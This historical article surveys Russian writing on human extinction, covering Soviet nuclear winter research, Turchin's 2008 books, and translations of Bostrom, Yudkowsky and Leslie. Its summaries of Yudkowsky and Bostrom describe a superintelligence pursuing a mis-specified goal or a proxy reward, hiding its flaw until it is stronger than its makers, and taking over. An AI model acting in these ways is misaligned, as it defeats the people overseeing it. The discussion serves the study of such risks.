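# Russian-language books on the risk of human extinction, 2007 to 2015

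## Russian writing on global catastrophe before 2008

Between 2007 and 2015 a small group of authors, most of them in Moscow, wrote books in Russian about how humanity might die out. Alexey Turchin published two surveys of the dangers in 2008, and in 2012 he and Mikhail Batin published *Futurology*, a study of possible futures that includes a chapter on global risks. Much of their theory came from philosophers writing in English, but scientists in their own country had calculated the climatic effects of a world war in 1983, and mathematicians there had been working on a general theory of catastrophes since the 1990s.

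This literature distinguishes disasters, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction, which people confuse in everyday speech. In a disaster, people die in one place or period while the society around them carries on, as after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. In a collapse of civilisation, states, industry and trade fail over most of the world and the population drops steeply, but survivors may rebuild, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. In 1971 the American systems scientist Jay Forrester presented a well-known scenario of collapse, based on a computer model that linked population, resources, capital, pollution and agriculture and projected the failure of the world economy by 2050.

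Turchin and Batin use "global catastrophe" for an event that kills all of humanity, while other authors apply the term to very large losses short of that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" is broader than extinction because it also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a few thousand people survived a nuclear war and their descendants never again rose above subsistence, Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe, but it would not be a global catastrophe in Turchin and Batin's sense.

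### Nuclear winter

Soviet scientists first quantified a global catastrophe at the Computing Centre of the USSR Academy of Sciences, where the applied mathematician Nikita Moiseev (1917–2000) was deputy director. Moiseev had made his name with work on the stability of liquid-fuelled rockets. In a short autobiography published in 1997, he dates his interest in the biosphere to the turn of the 1970s and says he thought a linked system of computer models was the only way to study it as a whole. His group spent about ten years building the system. Its first result was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would barely change the total productivity of plants but would shift rainfall, leaving some regions nearly lifeless and others more fertile.

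The nuclear war calculation drew on an idea that Paul Crutzen and John Birks published in 1982. Alexander Tarko, who built the Computing Centre's carbon model, describes the steps in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*. Bombed cities burn, and if enough fires merge, the updraught carries soot high into the atmosphere. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground darkens and cools while the sooty layer warms and rises further. Less rain falls to wash the soot out. Vladimir Aleksandrov simulated this sequence with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and ocean and presented the results in Helsinki in September 1983. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov (1984) published them in *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* ("On a computational experiment modelling the climatic consequences of nuclear war"). American groups reached similar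 figures independently. A second Soviet group formed around the atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn, and *The “nuclear winter” theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* covers his part.

Moiseev believed the calculation showed that nuclear war would wipe out humanity. The mathematician Georgy Malinetsky, who knew him, quotes the passage from his memoirs in *Прогноз стратегических рисков в научном творчестве Н. Н. Моисеева* ("The forecast of strategic risks in the scientific work of N. N. Moiseev", 2020). If both sides fired only 30 to 40 per cent of their arsenals at cities, Moiseev wrote, temperatures would fall below zero everywhere except on small ocean islands, the tropical forests would die, and humans could not live in the new biosphere. In the autobiography he calls nuclear war the death of the human race.

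Tarko's own figures do not support so strong a claim. With Yuri Svirezhev he led the ecological half of the work, which used Aleksandrov's temperatures to estimate which plants would survive. A war in July would kill all the vegetation of the Northern Hemisphere and about half the plants between the equator and 12°S. Farther south, in nearly all of Australia and much of southern Africa and South America, the temperature would fall by no more than 3°C and plants would suffer little. After a war in January, the tundra and northern forests of Siberia would lose only about a tenth of their vegetation. The climate would be close to normal after a year, and ocean plankton would recover within a few years. Famine on this scale could kill most of humanity, but in the model people in the far south would still have land with living plants, and sunlight would return.

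Tarko lists Brazil among the countries that the cold and dark could destroy, and he writes of a global catastrophe for the Earth and for civilisation, but he does not conclude that humanity would die out. Neither did Georgiy Stenchikov when he returned to the problem two decades later. *Ядерная зима в современной модели климата при существующих ядерных арсеналах* ("Nuclear winter in a modern climate model with existing nuclear arsenals"), by Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, summarises the results of the 1980s as a threat to world agriculture for at least a year.

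Politics influenced the strongest statements about nuclear winter. Aleksandrov spoke in the US Senate at Edward Kennedy's invitation and met the Pope, and Tarko himself acknowledges that the research served propaganda "in a good sense of the word". For the US Defense Nuclear Agency, Goure (1986) tracked both the research and its use as propaganda in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*. Forty years after the first calculations, Ginzburg and Samoylovskaya (2023) still call nuclear winter a hypothesis in *Гипотеза «ядерной зимы» и ответственная политика в ядерной сфере* ("The 'nuclear winter' hypothesis and responsible nuclear policy").

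Researchers at Moiseev's institute used artificial intelligence as a tool. According to Malinetsky, their work on AI and on economic models was meant to help a state steer the development of society. Another project simulated a confrontation between nuclear powers, in which the institute's staff played the presidents and a computer calculated the results of their decisions. Moiseev told Malinetsky that when students played the presidents, the game reached a nuclear exchange very quickly, so the danger in that exercise came from the human players. Malinetsky's article warns that machines may come to make military decisions faster than people can follow, so that a computer error starts the apocalypse, but this is his own fear from 2020, which he takes from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

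### Moiseev on the fate of civilisation

Moiseev left his post at the Computing Centre in 1986 and spent his last years on philosophy and ecological education, founding an ecological university in 1992. His books from this period include *Цивилизация на переломе* ("Civilisation at a Turning Point", 1996) and *Судьба цивилизации. Путь разума* ("The Fate of Civilisation: The Path of Reason", 1998). These books are based on what he called universal evolutionism, the view that Darwin's triad of heredity, variation and selection governs all complex systems, including human societies.

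He regularly named a "hard bifurcation of the climatic attractor" among the chief dangers, Malinetsky recalls. An attractor is the pattern of behaviour a system settles into in the long run, and a bifurcation is a change in the available patterns as some parameter varies. In a soft bifurcation the new state stays close to the old one and people can adapt, whereas in a hard one the system jumps to a very different state. On this view, slow warming could abruptly tip the climate into a regime for which nobody had prepared.

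Moiseev wrote about human survival, and one of his late essays is subtitled "a reminder to my pupils of the need for unity of action in order to survive". He approached the subject through the relation between humanity and the biosphere, and kept asking whether civilisation could change its ways in time. He was hopeful about computers, and used to tell Malinetsky that they had given people another universe, which people would manage to master.

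### The risk-management school

Malinetsky (often spelled Malinetskii in English-language journals) works at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he and Sergei Kurdyumov studied systems in which small causes can have very large effects. He proposed a mathematical treatment of accidents and emergencies in the preprint *Theory of Risk and Safety* (Malinetskii, 1998). Vorobyov, Malinetsky and Makhutov set out a fuller programme in *Управление риском и устойчивое развитие. Человеческое измерение* ("Risk management and sustainable development: the human dimension", 2000). They were responding to current conditions in Russia, where more than 300,000 people had died of unnatural causes in 1999 and the population was shrinking by nearly a million a year.

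The centre of the theory is a statistical observation. Engineers have usually assumed that deviations from the average follow the bell curve, under which very large ones are so rare that a designer can ignore them. Deaths in natural disasters follow a power law instead. If *N* is the number of disasters that kill at least *D* people, then

*N* ∝ *D*^(−*b*)

and the exponent *b* measures how quickly the worse events thin out. For the United States in the twentieth century the school's plots give about 1.39 for tornadoes, 1.35 for floods, 0.58 for hurricanes and 0.41 for earthquakes. A tornado that kills ten times as many people is thus about 25 times rarer, but an earthquake ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times rarer. If human height obeyed such a law, Malinetskii and Kurdyumov remark in *Nonlinear Dynamics and the Problems of Prediction*, ordinary people could easily run into thirty-metre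 genies.

An exponent below 1 also means that, under an ideal law of this kind, the average death toll has no finite value, because the rarest and largest events dominate the sum. Something outside the formula must limit the toll, such as the greatest energy that rock can store or, in the end, the number of people alive. This raises the question of how bad the worst events could be, which the school did not pursue. Its examples are Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Titanic*, stock-market crashes and the paralysis of a region whose main industry fails. The furthest goal that Vorobyov and colleagues set is a technical civilisation able to last for centuries rather than decades, so their worst case is national or social collapse. They call for a new culture of safety because the twentieth century brought nuclear power stations, hundreds of thousands of new chemicals, biotechnology, ways of managing mass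 consciousness and an information economy, but they do not list AI.

They also describe the "Cassandra effect", in which many people ignore a correct forecast and take no precautions, so a theory of risk has to study the audience as well as the hazard. The school's readers eventually encountered English-language work on extinction, and the website devoted to Kurdyumov now carries a Russian text of Bostrom's *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания* ("Threats to the existence of humanity: an analysis of extinction scenarios").

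### The transhumanists

The new books came from a different group, the transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. The Russian Transhumanist Movement dates from the early 2000s, and the futurologist Danila Medvedev was one of its founders, according to OpenExO's *Danila Medvedev*. Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a social movement"), examine its programme alongside those of the World Transhumanist Association and the American cryonics organisation Alcor.

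Valeria Pride is the pen name of Valerija Udalova, and library records also transliterate it as Prajd. She graduated in physics from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1984 and describes herself as a sociologist and futurist. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)* lists her as a member of the Movement's coordination council and general director of KrioRus, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. According to the profile, KrioRus dates from 2003 and has 51 people and 19 pets in its care. Medvedev co-founded the company, so the Movement and KrioRus had leaders in common.

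Turchin, born in 1973, writes on both existential risk and life extension. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he has worked since 2010 at the foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow. Batin founded it in 2008, according to the profile *Mikhail Batin* on the longevity site Lifespan.io. He came from business and regional politics, having run a consulting company until 2002 and chaired the federation of trade unions in the Kostroma region, north-east of Moscow, from 2005 to 2008. Both profiles are short and friendly to their subjects, but their dates show that Turchin's books of 2008 appeared before he joined Batin's foundation. The books were linked to organised transhumanism through Pride, who edited the series "Dialogues about the Future" with I. V. Sledzevsky. The second volume was Turchin's *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, with a brief preface by Bostrom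 (2008), *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.

People who hoped to live for centuries had a personal reason to think about extinction, because they expected to face dangers that others could leave to later generations. If the chance of human extinction is one in a thousand each year, someone with fifty years left has about a 95 per cent chance of escaping it, while someone who means to live another thousand years has about a 37 per cent chance, even if medicine defeats every disease. Clients of the cryonics company KrioRus are more exposed still, since their frozen bodies would not survive even a collapse that only cut off the supply of liquid nitrogen. Transhumanists also expected long life to come from biotechnology, nanotechnology and superhuman AI, each of which could kill on a vast scale through misuse or accident.

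### Were the 2008 books the first?

Whether Turchin's surveys were the first Russian books of their kind depends on how the kind is defined, since books on a single danger came much earlier. In 1985 Moiseev, Aleksandrov and Tarko published *Man and the Biosphere*, a scientific monograph with a chapter on nuclear winter. Another monograph, on the ecological and demographic consequences of nuclear war, followed in 1986. Tarko complains that no popular book or pamphlet on nuclear winter ever appeared in the Soviet Union or Russia, but general readers could learn about it from Moiseev's memoirs, which told the story in plain language.

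The earlier book closest in breadth is *Анатомия кризисов* ("The Anatomy of Crises") by Armand, Lyuri and Zherikhin (1999). Armand had worked with Tarko on plant losses in a nuclear winter. The book opens with the life of a star, which passes through a series of thresholds as its fuel burns down. The authors estimate that the Sun has at least two billion quiet years left. Their stated aim is to find the general types of crisis and the regularities in how crises arise and subside. Human extinction could be one case among many in such a theory, but the theory is not a survey of the ways people might die out.

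Turchin was therefore not the first Russian author to write about human extinction. Moiseev had already argued in print, with support from a climate model, that a war could wipe out humanity. But Turchin was the first Russian author to devote a whole book to human extinction and compare its possible causes, including AI.

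## Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Leslie in Russian

Turchin and Batin took much of their theory of extinction from four English-language works. Bostrom supplied a definition and a list of scenarios in a 2002 paper. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two book chapters in 2006, one on errors of judgement and one on AI. The fourth work was *The End of the World* (1996) by the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, who argued from probability theory that humanity is more likely to die out soon than people suppose. Turchin translated Bostrom's paper and both of Yudkowsky's chapters, so other Russian readers read Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas in his wording.

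### Bostrom's classification

The paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, as Bostrom, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, explained on the institute's website. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measures a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the number of people in danger, and intensity is how badly each of them would suffer. A terminal outcome either kills its victims or cripples them for good, while people can recover from an endurable one or learn to live with it. Scope and intensity together give a grid of six boxes:

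| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

In Bostrom's wording, the outcome in the last box would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom defines probability as the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but because people were unsure, Bostrom counts that test as the first existential risk created by humans. He treats global, terminal risks as a separate category because people learn to manage dangers by living through them, and nobody can learn from extinction that way. Malinetsky's school fitted curves to the death tolls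 of past disasters, but no such record exists for human extinction.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential disaster. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a *crunch*, people survive but never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a civilisation whose members have far outgrown present human limits. Exhausted resources or a world government that suppressed technology could cause this. In a *shriek*, people reach posthumanity but achieve only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. This could happen if one human mind, copied into a computer, made itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and imposed its own preferences. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation develops in a way that gradually and irreversibly destroys the things we value. The four names also appear in the title of a 1995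 book by the philosopher John Earman on singularities in physics, which Bostrom lists among his references.

Bostrom names eleven kinds of bang and puts them in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first. He thinks a destructive self-copying robot would be easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, and its makers would need no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could spot. Nuclear war is second. Third is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose operators switch it off. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. Its makers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into its highest goal. If someone then asked it to solve a mathematical problem, it would convert the solar system into a giant calculating device and kill the person who asked. An engineered virus is fifth, and Bostrom cites a real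 accident. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones.

Grey goo, the accidental release of self-copying machines, ranks below their deliberate misuse because engineers could build in safeguards, such as making the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature. Asteroids and runaway global warming come last.

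The order rests on Bostrom's own judgement, and he had little evidence about nuclear war. He writes that the climatic effects of a large war are not well known. His references include Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but no study of nuclear winter, Soviet or American. Russian readers of the translation would therefore have found no mention of the work Moiseev's institute had done on nuclear winter.

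The classification also sorts risks by outcome rather than cause. A flawed superintelligence appears among the bangs, where it kills everyone, and again among the shrieks, where it takes over and pursues faulty goals in a posthuman world. Bostrom admits that whether a future is a shriek depends on what one finds desirable. If a good future must contain as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died first, unless medicine or cryonics had saved them. He leaves open the moral question of whether a good future must meet that condition, but the founders of KrioRus had in effect already decided that it must.

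One can estimate humanity's chance of avoiding every such disaster by giving each scenario a probability and subtracting the sum from one, though the result is exact only if no two scenarios can happen together. Bostrom also looks for general facts that limit the answer without guesses about future technology. One is that we see no sign of other civilisations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, for instance at the origin of life, we may be safe, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations destroy themselves. Bostrom would therefore regard the discovery of independently evolved life on another planet as bad news.

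Humanity's survival so far does not show that it is hardy. Even if life dies out on most planets before intelligence evolves, any observers will find themselves on a planet where life survived.

### Yudkowsky on human error

Bostrom suspected that films and novels distort people's sense of which disasters are plausible, since a sudden extinction without heroes makes a poor story. Yudkowsky discussed such distortions at length. He wrote both of his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published it on 3 July 2008, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By then Yudkowsky (2007) had put the AI chapter on his website, where anyone could copy it for free.

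In the first chapter, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks", Yudkowsky begins by observing that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so mistakes are what should worry us. He then describes experiments by psychologists. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The combination cannot be more probable than the break alone, yet the second group gave higher estimates. In another experiment, people said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average offers were about $80, $78 and $88.

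Both results matter for any catalogue of catastrophes. Each detail an author adds to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Readers who respond almost equally to two thousand deaths and two hundred thousand may also see little difference between a war that kills most people and one that kills everybody, although Bostrom's subject is that difference.

### Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence

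In the draft of the second chapter, dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) reports that he found no major works to cite on the dangers of AI. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from statistics, and physicists can use a well-confirmed theory to rule out an accelerator disaster. Neither method works for AI, and he takes this as a reason to worry more.

He first notes that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works among humans because they share the same mental machinery. He argues that they share it because natural selection can build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has. If a complex trait needs ten genes and half the population carries each of them independently, only one individual in 1,024 has the complete set. An AI need not share any of this machinery, and he writes that two AI designs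 might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) found that people who said they believed God could attend to many things at once still retold stories as though God did one task at a time. Another group, who heard the same stories with an all-seeing computer called Uncomp in place of God, made the same error less strongly.

Since intuition fails, Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to work like civil engineers, who cannot predict the strength of an arbitrary heap of steel but can design a particular bridge, with a safety margin, and know that it will carry thirty tons. He feared that researchers would instead accumulate working algorithms without a deep understanding of the whole, and would believe, out of vague hope, that the result was friendly. He gave the example of early researchers who expected intelligence from layered neural networks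 trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, and compared them to alchemists. The example looks weaker now that networks trained this way underlie the most capable AI systems, but their makers understand only part of what happens inside them, which is the situation he warned about.

He argues that well-meaning builders could fail by choosing the wrong goal, and gives the example of communism. The first communists were idealists who expected workers' lives to improve. Anyone who programmed communism into an AI would be locking in a means instead of an end, so the machine could not abandon the policy on learning that it made people miserable.

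Builders could also choose a good goal but write code that pursues a different one. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat that happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. A weak system could produce smiles only by doing useful work, so nobody would notice the fault until the system was stronger than its makers. He illustrated this with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed every test its makers set but failed at the Pentagon, because the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story may be apocryphal. Hibbard replied that it does not apply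 in general to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards as it acts.

The last part of Yudkowsky's argument is about speed. A self-improving AI might resemble a nuclear chain reaction, in which growth depends on how many further events each event triggers. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. At 1.0006, it can grow without limit. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, adding layers slowly, and the pile crossed the threshold abruptly. The comparison shows that steady work can end in a sudden jump, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of the factor. He concludes that researchers cannot count on a long warning and should work on Friendly AI before they have an AI to apply it to.

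### Leslie and the doomsday argument

Leslie's book is mainly about the doomsday argument, according to the reading list in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk*, though he also discusses ethical and empirical questions. The physicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed and defended it in print. Bostrom also used Leslie's book as a source of facts, including the size of the world's plutonium stock.

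Suppose humanity will end either early, after 200 billion births, or much later, after 200 trillion, and you think these equally likely before considering your place in the order of births. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank is roughly 100 billion.

Now assume that you should reason as if you were a random member of everyone who ever lives. If there are *N* people in all, the chance of having any particular rank is 1/*N*. Your actual rank is thus a thousand times more probable on the first hypothesis than on the second, and Bayes' theorem gives

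P(early end | rank) = (½ × 1/200 billion) ÷ (½ × 1/200 billion + ½ × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001 ≈ 99.9%

Someone who first gave the early end a 50 per cent chance should now be nearly certain of it. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion births would take less than 800 years. The result still depends on the starting estimate. An estimate of 1 per cent should rise to about 91 per cent, and an estimate of 0.1 per cent should rise to about 50 per cent.

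The main objection, which the Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks raised in the early 1990s, is that the calculation leaves out a piece of evidence, namely that you exist at all. If there will be a thousand times as many people on the second hypothesis, there were a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them. Bostrom later named this principle the self-indication assumption: your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, in proportion to their number. With it, the odds of an early end against a late one become

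1:1 (starting odds) × 1:1000 (you exist) × 1000:1 (your rank) = 1:1

The cancellation is exact for any totals and starting odds, as long as both totals exceed your birth rank. Early extinction is then as probable as it seemed before you considered that rank.

Bostrom replies in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times more. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since our existence already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. Most people find this absurd, yet it follows from the self-indication assumption. Some defenders of the assumption, including the physicist Ken Olum, accept the philosopher's conclusion,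 so the story refutes the assumption only for people who trust their intuition about the story more.

Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument too, but for a different reason. The argument depends on a reference class, the group from which you count as a random sample. Suppose that on the second hypothesis everyone after the first 200 billion births is so unlike us that we could not sensibly think of ourselves as possibly being one of them. Both hypotheses then put 200 billion people in our class, a birth rank of 100 billion is equally probable on either, and the odds between them do not change. The weakness of this answer is that there is no agreed rule for deciding who belongs to the class. In the 2002 paper Bostrom writes that the argument may be sound in theory but that our actual case does not meet its conditions. On his website he still calls it "inconclusive—although not for any trivial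 reason".

Even someone who accepts the argument learns nothing from it about the cause of extinction. The argument applies the same factor of a thousand to a nuclear war, an engineered virus or a hostile AI that ended humanity at the same birth count, so it can raise the total in a survey of risks but cannot help rank them.

### Turchin's translations

The author note in *Futurology* credits Turchin with translations. One is the Russian text of Bostrom's 2002 paper on the Kurdyumov website, which gives his full name as translator at the end. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he also translated both of Yudkowsky's chapters and Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, and was responsible for all the Russian translations on the American foundation's site. His translation of the 2002 paper is undated. He cannot have translated Yudkowsky's chapters before they were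 drafted in 2006, and most likely did so in the years just before his own books of 2008.

The Kurdyumov site also carries Yudkowsky's AI chapter in English, so its readers, many of them mathematicians and physicists, could compare him with Bostrom without waiting for the Oxford volume. The chapter's licence allows copying but not derivative works, which include translations, so a translator needed Yudkowsky's separate consent.

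The Bostrom translation departs most from the original in its title. *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards* became, in Russian, "Threats to the existence of humanity. An analysis of extinction scenarios". The translated title drops "related hazards" and replaces "existential", Bostrom's broader term, with a plain reference to existence. A Russian reader who saw only the title would expect a paper about extinction, which defines only the category Bostrom calls "bangs".

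Turchin's names for the classes also changed the emphasis. He translated "crunch" as *сужение* ("narrowing"), which is gentler than the English and fits the idea of a future with fewer possibilities. But Bostrom defines the shriek by a narrow band of outcomes, so the Russian word for "crunch" echoes the definition of a shriek. Turchin translated "shriek" as *скрип*, the creak of a door or floorboard, which loses the suggestion of a cry of pain.

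Turchin printed the English in brackets beside his translation of one of Bostrom's sentences, so readers could check and correct it. In a note on technologies that governments should encourage, Bostrom concedes that criminals could misuse enhanced intelligence and dictators could misuse surveillance, and adds: "Unmixed blessings are hard to come by." Turchin's Russian is *Чистая благодать редко заходит в гости*, literally "Pure grace seldom comes to visit". He seems to have read "come by" as "drop in" rather than "obtain". *Благодать* also has a religious connotation that "blessing" has almost lost in this idiom. The translation still conveys that useful technologies have drawbacks.

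Turchin makes a more significant change in a note on mortality. Bostrom argues that if the people now alive are an important part of a desirable future, then the 150,000 deaths in the world each day belong to a disaster already in progress. Turchin's version calls this disaster a "potentially global catastrophe (creak)", with "creak" standing for Bostrom's "shriek". A shriek is by definition an existential disaster, whereas "global" on Bostrom's grid describes only scope and applies equally to the thinning of the ozone layer. Turchin was already using "global catastrophe" where Bostrom's scheme requires "existential", much as he and Batin later did, in their narrower sense, in *Futurology*.

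Bostrom's list of his own papers includes two more Russian translations, with no translators named. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), which he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, is about the chance that a physics experiment or a natural event destroys the Earth. They argue that the official safety report on the Brookhaven accelerator failed to consider that observers can exist only where no such disaster has yet happened, and they avoid this problem by using data on when planets formed. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), with Ćirković and Anders Sandberg, extends the point about observers to catastrophes that leave no one to record them.

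This record includes little on the ethics of extinction. Bostrom lists no Russian version of *Astronomical Waste* (2003), his main argument that many ethical theories should make the prevention of extinction a dominating concern. The Future of Humanity Institute notes Russian and Belorussian translations of his 2002 paper in its reading list, but none of Leslie's book, which has a chapter on the ethics of extinction. It also notes none of the philosopher James Lenman's essay *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), which argues that the date of our extinction does not matter as long as it is not very soon. Russian readers who relied on translations therefore had several texts on how to estimate the danger and much less on why extinction would be worse than other disasters that kill billions.

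Other translators took up the subject after *Futurology* appeared. Pavel Mokin translated a 2014 essay by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, *Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ* ("Why we need friendly AI"). They answer the objection that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral by arguing that intelligence and goals can vary independently, in people as well as in machines. In 2015 the Moscow publisher Mann, Ivanov and Ferber published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Russian, which the readers' site LiveLib lists under a title that begins "Artificial Intelligence". Amateurs translated Yudkowsky's 2015 collection of 333 essays, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which LiveLib also lists.

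## Turchin's two surveys of 2008

Turchin's *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* (2008), or "War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World", is a 320-page paperback from Evropa, a Moscow publisher known mainly for books on politics. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, described his *Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century* as an online book in the series "Dialogues about the Future". It also listed a 2008 English edition from Lulu, a self-publishing company that prints books on demand. Later writers cite a 2010 edition from the Moscow academic publisher URSS.

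Turchin later wrote that his attempts to translate the book into English had not worked well and that he was slowly turning its contents into articles instead. In 2015 he planned to rearrange the book so that each chapter opened with a chart, because his charts attracted more interest than plain text.

Bostrom's foreword has an odd English title, "Parenthetical Word", which is most likely a literal translation of *вводное слово*. The phrase can mean "introductory remarks", but it is also the standard Russian grammatical term for a parenthetical word such as "apparently" or "however". A translator who relied on a dictionary could easily have picked the grammatical sense. The institute's entry also gives "pp. 22", which could be the foreword's length or its page number.

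In remarks from 2015 and later, Turchin has described how he worked on *Structure*. He does not go through the book chapter by chapter, so the remarks are better evidence of his method than of what he concluded in 2008 about nuclear war, engineered disease or AI.

### The geologist's probe

In 2008 Turchin took the manuscript of *Structure* to a geologist, an old family friend, for review. They first discussed a 2003 proposal by the planetary scientist David Stevenson for sending instruments to the Earth's core. Stevenson wanted to open a deep crack and fill it with molten iron, at least 60,000 tons by Turchin's figure. Because iron is denser than rock, its weight would drive the crack downwards and carry a small probe with it.

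Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, had argued against the idea. The probe would leave a channel of molten debris, and the high pressure in the core might push this material up. Enough gas could then escape from the core to change the whole atmosphere and kill all life on Earth.

The geologist replied that his own institute had designed a simpler and cheaper version, a nuclear reactor that would melt its way down at 1,000 kilometres a month, reaching the core in about three months. The details were secret, and the institute had no money to build it. Turchin suggested that nobody should build it, because he thought such a probe could become the cheapest and most effective doomsday device, a weapon built to make the Earth uninhabitable. Its owner could then use it to blackmail the world. He was thinking of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had discussed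 such machines in 1960 as an extreme form of deterrence.

Turchin was most surprised by how easily he had come across the idea. A friend with no connection to the study of extinction knew of a new way to destroy humanity and had not fully recognised it as one. Turchin wondered how many more such ways scientists in other fields might know of.

Turchin's question is reasonable, but the story gives little support to the answer he implies. If only one scientist in a thousand knew of such a method, he would have been very lucky to meet one by showing his manuscript to a friend, so the encounter is some evidence that such knowledge is common. But he does not say how many other specialists he consulted without learning anything of the kind. The subject was also not chosen at random, because he and a geologist were already talking about a probe that might destroy the world when the geologist told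 him about another probe.

The story also counts only if the reactor would be lethal, and there are reasons to doubt that. A speed of 1,000 kilometres a month is nearly 40 centimetres a second. Melting a cubic metre of cold rock takes roughly six billion joules, so a probe with a cross-section of one square metre would need more than two billion watts, close to the heat output of a large power station's reactor. Deeper rock is hotter and takes less heat to melt, but the reactor would also have to survive there. Turchin heard the speed in conversation and had no design to check it against.

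Ćirković's mechanism is also uncertain. In cool rock, a metre-wide channel of melt would freeze within days or weeks of the probe's passing. Kimberlite eruptions, which carried diamonds to the surface, rose through narrow channels from depths of 150 kilometres or more without ending life on Earth. This shows that a narrow opening into the mantle is not enough to cause a disaster, but it does not rule out one from much deeper, since the core begins at about 2,900 kilometres.

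A blackmailer would also struggle to convince governments, since few would believe in a machine that nobody had tested. The remaining danger is a builder who wants to carry out the threat, or a scientific team that goes ahead because it considers the probe safe. The second danger alone justifies Turchin's advice not to build it, since even a slight chance of killing everyone outweighs what the probe could teach geologists.

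### Listing the risks

Turchin says that he likes to make exhaustive lists. The title of the Evropa book mentions 26 scenarios, while Bostrom had named eleven kinds of bang in 2002. By 2015 Turchin had reached about a hundred items, though he did not think all of them were really dangerous. These totals depend partly on how finely an author divides the subject. A war fought with engineered viruses could be one entry, two, or one for each kind of virus, so a longer list does not by itself show that the world is more dangerous.

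Turchin arranged the hundred items in a chart, which he compared to the periodic table. One axis showed the basic mechanism of the disaster, and the other showed the historical period in which it could happen. He based the periods on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technology will grow exponentially and produce extremely powerful inventions around the middle of this century. He also graded the risks as main, possible or hypothetical.

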